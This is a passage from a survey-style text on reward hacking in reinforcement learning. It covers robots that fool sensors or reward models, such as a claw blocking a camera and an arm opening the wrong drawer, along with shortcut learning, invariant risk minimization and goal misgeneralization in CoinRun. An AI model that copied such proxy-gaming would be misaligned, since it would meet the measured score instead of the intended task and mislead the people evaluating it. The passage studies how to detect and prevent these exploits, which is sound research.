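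## Exploits that work on physical robots

A policy trained on a physical robot can't exploit a simulator's contact code. But it still learns from a proxy reward, and an exploit of the scoring rule can survive any change that doesn't alter the rule. Hardware also adds a source of error, because a real robot needs a camera, a marker or a switch to estimate an object's position, whereas a simulator can read the exact position from memory.

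### From the physical state to the reward

The reward on a real robot depends on a chain:

x → m = h(x) → r = g(m)

x is the physical state, such as where the robot and a cup are. The instrument h turns this state into a measurement m, such as a camera image, and the scoring rule g turns the measurement into a reward r. The designer cares about x, but training depends on r.

Suppose a robot is holding a cup in one state and only appears to be holding it in another. If both states produce the same image, any scoring rule based on that image gives them the same reward, so the team needs another sensor. If the images differ but both score highly, a better scoring rule could be enough.

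*End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) mentions earlier projects that used thermal cameras to track liquids, motion capture to track objects and accelerometers to detect whether a door had opened. The last column of this table gives invented examples of how a robot could fool some common instruments.

| Instrument | What the reward assumes | How a robot could score without doing the task |
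|---|---|---|
| Marker on an object | The marker moves with the object | Knock the marker off and push it to the target |
| Bumper switch | No press means no collision | Hit obstacles with a part that has no bumper |
| Contact sensor in a gripper | Pressure means a firm grasp | Press the gripper against the table |
| Accelerometer on a door | Movement means the door is opening | Shake the door |
| Camera and learned success detector | Images that look successful are successful | Find a pose that the detector misjudges |

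*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) imitates two sensor faults in simulation. A four-legged robot got a bonus for hitting the ground hard while moving forward, as if its motion sensor had overloaded. Another simulated robot got a bonus for running fast with its front end low, as if a sensor that estimates speed from moving images had failed. A standard learning algorithm exploited both bonuses and did worse at the intended task. The researchers added the faults themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how often real sensors have such faults.

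### The claw in front of the camera

The best-known case of a robot exploiting a camera's view also took place in simulation. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tried to train a robot claw to grasp objects without a hand-written reward function. A person watched pairs of short video clips and chose the clip in each pair that looked closer to success, and the system inferred a reward from these choices. According to Dharna and colleagues, the claw learned to block the camera's view of the object, which looked like a grasp from that angle. Christiano's team corrected this by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth.

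The claw was simulated, but the trick doesn't depend on an error in the physics, and a real claw could block a real camera in the same way. So the exploit would still work after a repair to the contact code, random changes in friction and a move to a second simulator. A second camera at the side would expose it immediately.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, found something similar in models that generate videos of robots at work. Their study didn't involve a physical robot either. They trained the models against two automatic graders and found high-scoring clips in which blur, shadows or a blocked view hid physical defects. One of these clips scored 0.79 out of 1 for visual quality. Their replacement grader gives no credit if the clip doesn't show whether an essential part of the task happened.

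### Success detectors trained from photographs

Singh and colleagues trained a real robot, a seven-joint Sawyer arm that received only camera images, to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box and put a book into an empty slot on a shelf. For each task, the researchers supplied 80 images of success and trained a classifier to estimate the probability that a new image showed success. The reward was the logarithm of this probability.

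A classifier trained once in this way is easy to exploit, because the policy can reach states that were missing from the training images and that the classifier wrongly labels as successes. The researchers tried two corrections. In the first, a person labeled 25 to 75 images per task, each chosen because the classifier currently rated it most likely to be a success. The second, which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2018, keeps training the classifier to treat images from the robot's attempts as failures. The table shows success rates over 10 trials.

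| Task | Classifier trained once | With a person's labels | With the robot's own attempts | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the mug | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Drape the cloth | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Shelve the book | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

The improvements are consistent with the policies having exploited the classifier. But Singh and colleagues don't describe what the arm did in the first column, and a policy can also fail because it never learns the task. In their simulated door-opening task, policies trained with a correct reward given only for success also failed in nearly every run.

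A clearer case comes from their cloth experiment, where they trained a comparison policy whose reward depended only on how close the gripper was to a chosen point. The arm moved straight to that point and did not drape the cloth. The position reading was correct, but closeness to the point was the wrong measure of success. This policy also couldn't see the cloth, and the researchers included it to show why the task needs vision. Policies that used camera images and a corrected classifier draped the cloth every time.

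### Opening the wrong drawer

Training a new classifier for every task takes work, so researchers now also use general reward models, which score a video against a written instruction. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that one such model raised success on four real-robot tasks from about 30% to about 90% within 200 practice episodes. The model's training data included many examples in which the video and instruction did not match.

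In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on 2,831 real-robot episodes and found none that did well on every kind of task. Rewards from their own model trained a real robot better than rewards from Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, but not as well as rewards from people. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) found that rewording an instruction can change the reward for the same robot movement.

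*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-measured exploit on a physical robot. A robot arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The researchers started with a policy trained to imitate demonstrations and trained it further in simulation. They rewarded some copies using Robometer, a general reward model that estimated from eight video frames whether the task had succeeded. They rewarded others for how far the middle drawer had opened, which the simulator could measure exactly.

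They then ran the policies on a real Franka arm without further training, in a setup that matched the simulated one. A trial counted as a wrong-drawer failure if the arm pulled the upper drawer at least 2 centimetres further and did not open the middle one far enough. Each row covers 120 real trials.

| Reward in the further training | Opened the middle drawer | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
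| No further training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| True opening of the middle drawer | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Repaired Robometer | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Robometer training nearly tripled the wrong-drawer failures. Their rate was 14.2 percentage points higher than with training on the true opening, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25. This exploit still worked when moved from simulation to a real robot because the arm did open a drawer, though the wrong one. Someone who checked only whether the learned movement still worked on hardware would have accepted it.

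Luo and colleagues also had Robometer score the real videos from the starting policy. Wrong-drawer failures averaged 0.59, successes 0.34 and other failures 0.01. The reward is therefore flawed on real images too, and training directly on the robot could have reinforced the same behaviour.

### Why both success and failure increased

In the starting policy's simulated attempts, Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the comparison was limited to wrong-drawer failures. The overall figure was higher because most failures achieved very little and were easy to recognize. Lee and colleagues had found, in simulation, that more accurate reward models generally train better policies. The drawer result is compatible with that finding, but it shows that a reward model can be accurate on average and still fail to recognize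 a specific kind of failure.

The effect follows from how this kind of training reweights behaviour. It rewards high scores but penalizes moving far from the starting policy. If π₀(τ) is the starting probability of an attempt τ and r(τ) is its reward, the best policy under these conditions is

π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) · e^(r(τ)/β)

where a larger β means a stronger penalty for change. When β is large, a type of outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all attempts.

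In the simulated drawer task, 17% of attempts initially succeeded, with an average score of 0.64, and 14% were wrong-drawer failures, with an average of 0.61. The remaining 69% averaged about 0.18. In a simplified calculation that gives every attempt its group's average score and sets β to 0.5, successes rise to about 30% and wrong-drawer failures to about 23%. Actual training produced 27% and 25%. Both outcomes replaced attempts that achieved little, so tracking the success rate alone would not have revealed the increase in wrong-drawer failures.

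Stronger optimization can make a policy perform worse. In a restricted simulated version, training could only choose among 24 fixed noise patterns that steered the policy. In one run, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts, and successes fell from 12 to 4.

The repair removed the credit for moving the wrong object. After each simulated attempt, the researchers put every object that the instruction didn't name back where it had started, made new images and had Robometer score those. An attempt that had opened only the upper drawer now appeared to have achieved nothing. A control that made new images without moving anything back still increased wrong-drawer failures, so the repair depended on resetting the objects. The method needs a simulator during training, because nobody can easily reset a real scene and film the attempt again.

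### Misleading measurements in a humanoid's training

Measurements other than the reward can also mislead a team. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) describes four layers at which a measured quantity diverged from the intended behaviour during the training of a 1.91-metre humanoid. The work was entirely simulated and used one training run, so it can't show how common these problems are. But none of the problems depends on faulty physics, so a team could make the same mistakes with a real robot.

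| Layer | What the measurement suggested | What was wrong | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | At a drift of 0.2 metres a second, the robot still earned 85% of the reward for standing still | It crept forward when told to stand | An added penalty proportional to speed |
| Curriculum (when to make training harder) | Average joint error was 0.06 to 0.07 radians, well under the limit of 0.25 | The hip missed its target by about 1 radian and both feet stayed down | Check the largest error and whether the foot leaves the ground |
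| Evaluation | 88% of robots fell after a weak push and 50% after one four times as strong | Every push came at the same point in the robots' stride | Push each robot at a random time |
| Reference motion | The leg-lift movement respected every joint limit | The body's centre of mass was 21 centimetres to the side of the supporting foot | Tilt the supporting leg to shift the weight |

The first problem came from the shape of the reward. A robot told to stand still received e^(−v²/0.25), where v is its speed in metres a second, so moving at 0.02 metres a second lost it only 0.0016 of a possible 1. Even a small gain in balance from creeping forward could outweigh that loss. The correction subtracted 1.5v from the reward, a penalty of 0.03 at the same speed, and reduced the drift to between 0.01 and 0.04 metres a second.

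The second problem came from averaging the error across joints and over time. If one of ten joints misses its target by 1 radian for 30% of a movement, it adds only 0.03 radians (1 × 0.3 / 10) to the average error. Because the average stayed low, the curriculum made the reference movement larger at every check, although the robot had not learned to lift its leg.

Random exploration can also change a sensor reading in a way that looks like the policy's own behavior. During training, the measured foot height reached 61% to 69% of its target because random ankle commands tipped the foot onto its toe. Without the randomness, the policy didn't lift the foot at all. Bora then counted height only when the foot pressed on the ground with less than 1 newton of force.

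The pushing test and the reference motion were mistakes in the set-up that didn't depend on a policy exploiting them. With random timing, 3% of walking robots fell after the weak push and 47% after the strong one. Seven separate changes to the reward, starting positions and exploration failed because the reference motion was impossible for a robot to hold without falling.

### Ugly solutions that meet the goal

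A strange movement may not be an exploit of the measurement. In one version of Bora's humanoid, the reward had no term for the waist, and the robot walked with its waist twisted to the 45-degree limit at every step. It earned more reward than the corrected policy and fell less often (2.8% of cases versus 5.3%). This would have been an ugly but working solution if the team had wanted only stable walking. The team also wanted to control the waist, so the final version told the robot which waist angle to hold and rewarded it for doing so.

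The behavior of a simulated humanoid described by Dharna and colleagues is harder to classify. Batra and colleagues were looking for varied ways of moving, including different amounts of foot contact. When they removed the rule that ended an attempt after a fall, the robot dropped to the ground and slid on its hips with its feet almost entirely in the air. The measurement was correct, and the robot did move forward. This might be acceptable if the goal was a new way to move, but not if it was walking.

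A separate measurement can distinguish such solutions from ones that only fool a sensor. A side camera would show that the claw was not holding anything, but would confirm that the humanoid was sliding along with its feet off the ground.

### Few documented cases

This literature contains few well-documented exploits on physical robots. The drawer experiment is the strongest example, but its policies learned the behaviour in simulation. The cloth-draping arm learned on hardware but did not fool a sensor. The Sawyer classifiers were probably exploited during training on the physical robot, although nobody recorded how.

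Informal lists also include a path-following Lego robot, but this case is best treated as an anecdote. The abstract of *Lego Mindstorms Robots as a Platform for Teaching Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, 2004) confirms that a learning algorithm ran on a physical robot and gave different results on two tasks, but it doesn't mention an exploit. Of the 12 cases that Dharna and colleagues classify as flawed rewards or environments, only one, an evolved circuit that picked up radio signals from nearby computers, ran on physical hardware.

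Such exploits may be rare partly because real robots train for fewer steps than simulated ones. Singh and colleagues' longest run lasted about 25,000 steps, or four hours. Bora's simulated humanoid trained for about 660 million steps, more than 26,000 times as many, which gave it far more chances to find a flaw. Lee and colleagues note that most early work trained policies in simulation before moving them to robots, and that later training on real robots often relied on people to judge success.

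Reporting is also incomplete. Dharna and colleagues write that researchers seldom document such behaviour formally, and 16 of their 26 anecdotes were previously unrecorded. Researchers may fix a bad reward and publish only the version that worked. The Open Ant team, for instance, described its foot-jittering exploit but gave no figures for it.

Some exploits may go unnoticed. In the drawer experiment, Robometer training raised the success rate on the real arm from 10.8% to 17.5%, so a team that recorded only successes would have seen an improvement. Luo and colleagues found the problem because they also recorded which drawer moved. To test a reward model before using it, they suggest having a person label videos of the starting policy and checking whether wrong-object failures score above average. Labeling is manageable for 120 trials, but much harder for the 5,040 attempts in one of their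 training runs.

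## Exploits compared with shortcut features and causal invariance

Image classifiers sometimes fail in new settings, much as an exploit fails outside its simulator. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes classifiers that recognize cows well until a cow appears somewhere unusual, such as a beach. Most cows in the training pictures stood on grass, so the classifiers learned to rely on the grass. A causal theory of such failures explains why changing the environment exposes some bad solutions, but its main assumption is false for many exploits.

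### Recognizing cows by the grass

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions, such as real-world use. A standard benchmark can't expose a shortcut because its test examples come from the same source as the training examples. If nearly all the cows in both sets stand on grass, a model that detects grass instead of cows will score well on both.

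The researchers demonstrate this with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network could tell them apart by shape, by position or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It used position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes. Changing only the size of the shapes would not have revealed this, although it would have exposed a network that counted pixels.

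Nothing in the training pictures showed that shape was the intended feature. Geirhos and colleagues write that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", although people often have clear expectations. They also cite a more serious case, in which a classifier detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and used the hospital's pneumonia rate in its predictions.

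The well-known story about the tank-recognizing network also describes a shortcut, but its truth is doubtful, and Geirhos and colleagues call it the "tank legend".

### Predictions from direct causes

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, give a more exact account of why some predictions hold up in new environments. They want to predict an outcome Y from a set of variables X_S, using data from several environments. They call the prediction invariant if

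Y = g(X_S, ε)

where the function g is the same in every environment. The error ε, which is the part of Y that the variables can't predict, is independent of X_S and has the same distribution everywhere. The variables themselves can change in any way from one environment to another.

For linear models without feedback loops, Peters and colleagues prove that the direct causes of Y meet this condition, as long as no environment intervenes on Y itself. A model that uses all the direct causes and nothing else will therefore make the same pattern of errors in every such environment.

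A model that predicts an outcome from indirect causes may fail in a different environment. Suppose a robot's battery voltage sets its motor speed, which sets its walking speed. If one environment adds a device that holds the motors at a constant speed, voltage will stop predicting walking speed, but motor speed will still predict it. A model can also fail if it leaves out one of several direct causes.

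Peters and colleagues use this property to search for causes. Their method tries every set of variables, keeps the sets whose prediction errors look the same in all the environments, and reports the variables that appear in every set it kept. With high probability, all of those variables are direct causes. Researchers don't need to know what changed in each environment, as long as the way the outcome arises stayed the same. But if the environments are all identical, too many sets pass and the method can't single out any cause.

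### One stable feature and one unstable feature

This search needs a list of meaningful variables, which a picture made of pixels doesn't supply. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, therefore try to learn the variables as well. They split a predictor into a part Φ, which turns the raw input into features, and a part w, which turns the features into a prediction. Let R_e be the average error in environment e. The objective is to

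minimize Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to w being the best possible choice for the features Φ in every environment e.

Without the constraint, this would be ordinary training on the combined data. The constraint rules out features whose relationship with the outcome varies, because the best way to use them would differ between environments.

Arjovsky and colleagues give an example with two features:

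X₁ = noise with variance σ²

Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂. The variance σ² is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The table shows the weights that best predict Y in each environment.

| Features used | Best weights when σ² = 10 | Best weights when σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

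Of these three choices, only X₁ has the same best weight in both environments, so only X₁ satisfies the constraint. But when σ² is 10, its mean squared error is 10, compared with 0.91 for the rule that uses both features. Ordinary training would therefore rely heavily on X₂.

If σ² is still 10 but a new environment fixes X₂ at 100 regardless of Y, the error of the rule based on X₁ stays at 10, while the error of the two-feature rule rises to about 8,283.

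The researchers found the same pattern with pictures of handwritten digits. The task was to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, but they deliberately gave a quarter of the pictures the wrong label. They also coloured each picture red or green. The colour agreed with the label in 80% of pictures in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

| Method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
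|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey pictures | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Because of the wrong labels, no rule based on the digit's shape could exceed 75% accuracy on average. The shape rule is stable but scores lower in training than the colour rule, just as the invented walker's ordinary gait scores lower than its stamping.

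### Too few environments and too many good models

Invariant risk minimization worked in that experiment with only two training environments, but it can need many more. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses a model with invariant features, which have a fixed relationship with the label, and environmental features, whose relationship with the label varies. If the raw data are a linear mixture of these features, the method is sure to find the best invariant rule only when there are more training environments than environmental features. With ten environmental features and ten environments, there is generally a rule that uses environmental features, satisfies the method's constraint and has a lower training error than the invariant rule.

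The non-linear case is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a classifier that matches the invariant rule on nearly all the training data but uses the environmental features for inputs far from that data. It incurs almost no penalty for variation under the method. In a sufficiently different environment, it behaves like an ordinarily trained classifier, and if the relationship between the environmental features and the label reverses there, its accuracy can fall almost to zero. The proof shows that such a classifier exists, not that training would usually find it. But a tester who tried only environments similar to the training ones would be unlikely to detect it.

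More environments would help, but Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that if the training environments covered nearly all the possibilities, ordinary training should work about as well.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe a different problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere.

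A simple model of an epidemic shows how this happens. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β measures how fast infected people pass on the disease and D is the number of days they stay infectious. We can therefore estimate only this difference from early data. It is 0.3 per day if β is 0.8 and D is 2, and also if β is 0.4 and D is 10. But the standard equations predict that about 8% of the population will be infected at the peak in the first case and about 40% in the second.

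D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in image classifiers. They trained 50 copies of one classifier, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the random choices made during training. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated pictures, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures did not reliably predict its accuracy on pixelated ones.

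D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from cases such as the coloured digits, where the unstable rule scores higher and ordinary training favours it every time. When several rules score equally well, small chance differences in training can decide which one the model learns. A retraining test should therefore use several random seeds. If two of ten retrained walkers stamp and eight walk, a team that trained only one could easily draw the wrong conclusion about its repair.

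### An agent that learned to go right

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and tries to reach a coin while avoiding monsters and obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and no other reward. The levels varied widely, but the coin was always at the far right.

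The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal.

To test whether the agent was heading for the wall at the end of the level or simply going right, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. A second network, which helped train the policy by estimating future reward, gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall. The presence of a coin did not clearly change those estimates, so the two networks had learned different substitutes for the coin.

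Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much less likely to miss it and run to the end. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and reported that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a level also learned to collect coins elsewhere.

A policy that ignores the coin loses at most 2% of its reward when 2% of the levels have random coins. This small loss can matter because going to the coin scores just as well in the other 98%. An exploit usually scores higher than the intended behaviour, so it can keep a higher average score until a much larger share of the simulator's versions lack the flaw. Enough randomization to correct a shortcut may therefore leave an exploit in place.

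Going right was also not an exploit in the training levels, because the agent collected the coin as its designers wanted. Langosco and colleagues distinguish their cases from flawed rewards on similar grounds. A flawed reward gives the unwanted behaviour a high score, whereas the reward in CoinRun was correct and the agent scored poorly once the coin had moved.

A drop in score doesn't show whether a policy has lost its abilities or is pursuing the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues propose a way to calculate whether a path is better explained by the policy pursuing some goal or by fixed reactions to what it saw. In a small grid world, the calculation gave a probability above 99.9% that a path to the goal's old position was goal-directed, and about 7% for a path that wandered randomly from an unfamiliar starting point. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments, but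 watching the policy can serve a similar purpose. If a walker keeps stamping on the spot after a patch, it has probably failed for a different reason than one that tries to walk and trips.

### Surfing on a box really does win

Adding grass behind a horse in a photograph doesn't make the horse a cow, even if a classifier uses grass to recognize cows. By contrast, when a hide-and-seek agent surfs on a box to reach the hiders, the surfing does help it win. An experimenter could confirm this by preventing agents from climbing onto boxes and counting how many fewer games they win. The exploit depends on a real causal mechanism in the training simulator, and it fails elsewhere because that mechanism is absent.

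A shortcut feature can have a causal link to the outcome it predicts. In the example from Arjovsky and colleagues, X₂ is unstable even though Y causes it, which is why Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid calling such features "spurious". Shortcuts and exploits differ in the direction of causation, since changing X₂ would not change Y, but preventing the surfing would change who wins.

A simplified equation for the invented walker shows why this matters for the theory:

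distance = a × (ordinary steps) + c × (stamps) + ε

With the contact error in place, c is positive. If the team varies how often the walker steps and stamps, the equation's errors will keep the same pattern. With enough variation, the method of Peters and colleagues will correctly identify stamping as a direct cause of distance, so it gives no grounds for rejecting the exploit.

The patch reduces c to zero, which changes how the outcome arises, and the theorem excludes interventions of this kind. As long as the walker keeps stamping, no subset of these two variables will predict distance with the same errors before and after the patch.

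Someone defending the theory could add a variable k, which is 1 if the contact error is present and 0 if it is absent:

distance = a × (ordinary steps) + c × k × (stamps) + ε

This equation holds in both simulators, and the patch changes only k. It correctly predicts that stamping will fail on a floor without the error. But stamping is still a direct cause of distance whenever k is 1. The designers can't learn from the equation that k is a defect and the effect of ordinary steps is acceptable physics, so they have to supply that judgement through their choice of environments.

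The theory can favour an exploit when the flaw is in the score. In NetHack, the Oracle's true position normally determines where its symbol appears on the map, and the symbol's position determines whether the benchmark records a success. The symbol's position is therefore the direct cause of a recorded success, and the Oracle's true position is only an indirect cause. A method that looks for direct causes would choose the symbol, which is what the hallucinating agent manipulated. To favour the intended behaviour, researchers would have to define the outcome as an actual meeting with the Oracle and measure whether one had occurred.

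The theory fits much better when a change does not affect the mechanism that produces the outcome. Helff and colleagues (2026) made such a change when they renamed the trains in their puzzles. They tested only this kind of puzzle and leave open whether their results extend to mathematical or causal reasoning.

### Which theorems apply to policies

A policy's actions affect what it encounters next, so results about prediction don't automatically apply to it. Peters and colleagues leave open how far their approach extends to feedback loops, and their linear result excludes loops that include the outcome. A walker creates such a loop at every step, because its current speed affects how its foot lands, which in turn affects its next speed.

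In *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020) extend the idea to reinforcement learning. Their environments have the same underlying physics and reward and differ only in what the agent observes. They prove that, under these and some further assumptions, a policy can ignore every variable that has no direct or indirect effect on the reward.

The direct causes of reward alone aren't enough, because a policy has to plan for later rewards. In a standard task where a cart balances a pole, the cart's position and the pole's angle determine the reward at each moment, but predicting future reward also requires knowing how fast both are changing. Zhang and colleagues' theorem supports tests that move a camera or change the lighting. It doesn't cover a repair to the contact code, because that changes the physics.

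In *Invariant Policy Learning*, Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues (2021) study single decisions, such as choosing a patient's dose of the blood thinner warfarin. Patients' characteristics can differ between environments, including some that the policy can't observe, but the reward must depend on the dose and those characteristics in the same way. Under suitable assumptions, the best invariant policy is guaranteed to generalize to new environments. They also find that this kind of invariance matters only when some relevant characteristics are hidden.

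If the contact error were modeled in this framework as a hidden variable that some environments switch off, the guarantee wouldn't apply. The reward for stamping would change between environments even if the policy's observations stayed the same, so no set of observations would make the reward invariant. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* (2023) relaxes the requirement by letting outcomes differ between environments as long as the effects of actions stay the same. A patch violates this weaker condition too, because it is meant to change the effect of stamping.

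Arjovsky and colleagues suggest applying their method to reinforcement learning by treating episodes as different environments. Taken literally, this would require one policy to be the best possible in every version of the simulator. In the invented example where exploiting a flaw scored 100 and legitimate behaviour scored 60, neither the legitimate policy nor the exploit qualifies, because the exploit scores higher where the flaw is present and lower where it is absent. Only the switching policy, which uses the exploit just where it detects the flaw, qualifies. The constraint would therefore favour keeping information about the flaw.

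A more recent theorem has a similar implication. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that any agent that keeps its regret low across a large enough set of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of how its data arise. Regret is how far the agent's reward falls short of the best possible in each environment. But such a model can help an agent exploit a flaw as well as avoid one. In the invented example, the legitimate policy has a regret of 40 wherever the flaw is present, while the switching policy has none in either version.

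## How the choice of changes encodes the designer's intent

Every form of the environment test relies on designers to decide which features of a simulator count as defects. This leads to the objection that the test is circular:

1. Whether a strategy survives depends on the perturbation family.
2. Nothing in the policy or the simulator determines the right family.
3. People choose the family by judging what should not matter to a good strategy.
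4. Testers therefore use the test to apply a view of the designer's intent, and cannot use it to discover one.

### Checking the premises

The first premise is hard to dispute. Any strategy that achieves something depends on something, so some change will defeat it. It will also survive any change that doesn't affect it; for example, a policy that senses only joint angles will survive any repainting of the floor. If a strategy has to work in every member of the family, adding members can turn a pass into a failure but never the reverse, and no strategy would pass if the family included every possible change.

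The second premise is mostly right, but changing the simulator's time step is a partial exception. A physics engine approximates the solution of some equations of motion, and the time step is not part of those equations. If the walker skids at 4 metres a second with a 5-millisecond time step but barely moves with a half-millisecond one, the speed came from the approximation. The team can learn this without any opinion about walking, but it still has to treat the equations as correct and the code as an imperfect copy of them. Changing the time step also can't reveal a fault in the equations. In the robotic fish's simulator, thrust depended only on the tail's speed, so the rapid flutter would work at any time step.

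The third premise is too simple, because people also choose families for convenience. Jakobi writes that the amount of computing required may largely determine what goes into the base set, the list of interactions on which a controller may rely. For the T-maze, he chose interactions that were the same in a maze and in a plain corridor, because these were easy to model. A controller that relied on the shape of the junction would have failed in the simulator, although nobody had decided that a good controller should ignore it. When a family comes from a programmer's shortcut, the test result may not reflect anyone's intent.

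A team that decides its walker shouldn't gain speed from an error in the simulator's contact physics still needs the test to learn whether it does. The reasoning becomes circular only if the team then cites the walker's failure in the test as proof that relying on the error was unacceptable.

### The humanoid that slid on its hips

Two reasonable families of changes can lead to opposite verdicts on the simulated humanoid that slid along on its hips. *Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (Batra, Fontaine and colleagues, 2023) describes the algorithm that produced it. Instead of a single best gait, the algorithm collects many different ones. It arranges them in a grid by how much of the time each foot touches the ground, and looks for a high-scoring gait in every cell. In one jumping gait, for example, the left foot touched the ground 30% of the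 time and the right foot 22%. The score rewarded forward progress and stability and penalized energy use.

Simulated humanoids usually have a height rule, which ends an attempt when the torso drops too low. The researchers told Dharna and colleagues that they removed the rule to see what the algorithm would find. They had assumed no gait could keep both feet off the ground the whole time, but the hip slide nearly did.

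Batra and colleagues don't report testing this slide with changed friction or mass. Suppose both the slide and an ordinary walk would still work under those changes.

| Perturbation family | Hip slide | Ordinary walk |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate changes of friction and mass | Survives (supposed) | Survives (supposed) |
| Height rule restored | Fails | Survives |
| Ceiling just above the sliding robot's head | Survives | Fails |

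A team building a household robot might choose the second family, while a team building a robot to search under collapsed floors might choose the third, even though the robot and its movements would be the same.

Restoring the height rule is also an odd test, because the rule forbids low postures, so a sliding robot is certain to fail. The team learns nothing new about how the slide works, whereas it might from a friction test. A team that rejects the slide this way has stated a requirement, which it is entitled to do, but it hasn't found evidence of an exploit.

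The height rule works as part of the reward. *DeepMimic* (2018), a paper on training simulated characters to imitate example movements, explains that a character gets no reward for the rest of an episode once a fall has ended it. A robot that could earn 1 point at each of 1,000 time steps would miss out on about 980 points by falling at step 20. Ending the episode also speeds up learning, because otherwise much of the early training data would show characters struggling on the ground. A rule that a programmer added for that purpose can therefore end up defining what counts as walking. *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (2017) reports that results for a simulated humanoid tended to be sensitive to this rule, as well as to the reward and the learning algorithm.

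Some researchers now deliberately use the rules for ending an episode to define a task. In *Reference-Free Humanoid Skateboarding via Termination-Shaped Reinforcement Learning* (2026), longer episodes meant the robot stayed within the permitted conditions for longer. Early policies moved the board fast, but the robot's foot often shifted relative to the board. Sustained skating appeared only when this shifting decreased. The board's final speed averaged 0.27 metres a second.

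Dharna and colleagues don't settle how to classify the hip slide. They write that height rules suppress other "functional solutions", but then call the slide an exploit.

### Renaming trains or repainting them

The train puzzles of Helff and colleagues also depend on a choice of what to change. Logic guarantees that a rule about colours still holds when the trains get new names, but the researchers chose to change the names and keep the colours. In the two-train example, where only the eastbound train0 has a red car, someone could instead swap the colours and keep the names.

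| Answer | New names, same colours | Same names, swapped colours |
|---|---|---|
| "A train with a red car is eastbound" | Passes | Fails |
| "train0 is eastbound, train1 is westbound" | Fails | Passes |

The verdicts reverse, and logic can't settle which are right, because "train0" and "red" are both just labels in the program. Helff and colleagues have a good reason for their choice, since the task is to find "the key underlying relational pattern in the train attributes". But a railway clerk who needed to record where each train was going, in a yard that often repainted its cars, would prefer the list.

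Changing both the names and the colours would reject every answer to this puzzle, including these two. Without those labels, the puzzle has two trains with one car each, and no rule can tell them apart. A family of changes therefore has to preserve whatever the right answer depends on.

### Partial specifications in software testing

Software testers have a similar difficulty, because they often don't know what a program's correct output is. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues) calls this the test oracle problem and notes that a person has to judge the output if no automatic method can. Metamorphic testing reduces the problem by having the tester state how the output should respond when the input changes. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a program that computes sines. A tester may not know the sine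 of 12 but does know that sin(x) = sin(π − x), so the program has a fault if it gives clearly different results for 12 and π − 12.

Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026), in *Gimitest*, state the general form. For a program P and any two inputs x and y,

r_in(x, y) ⇒ r_out(P(x), P(y))

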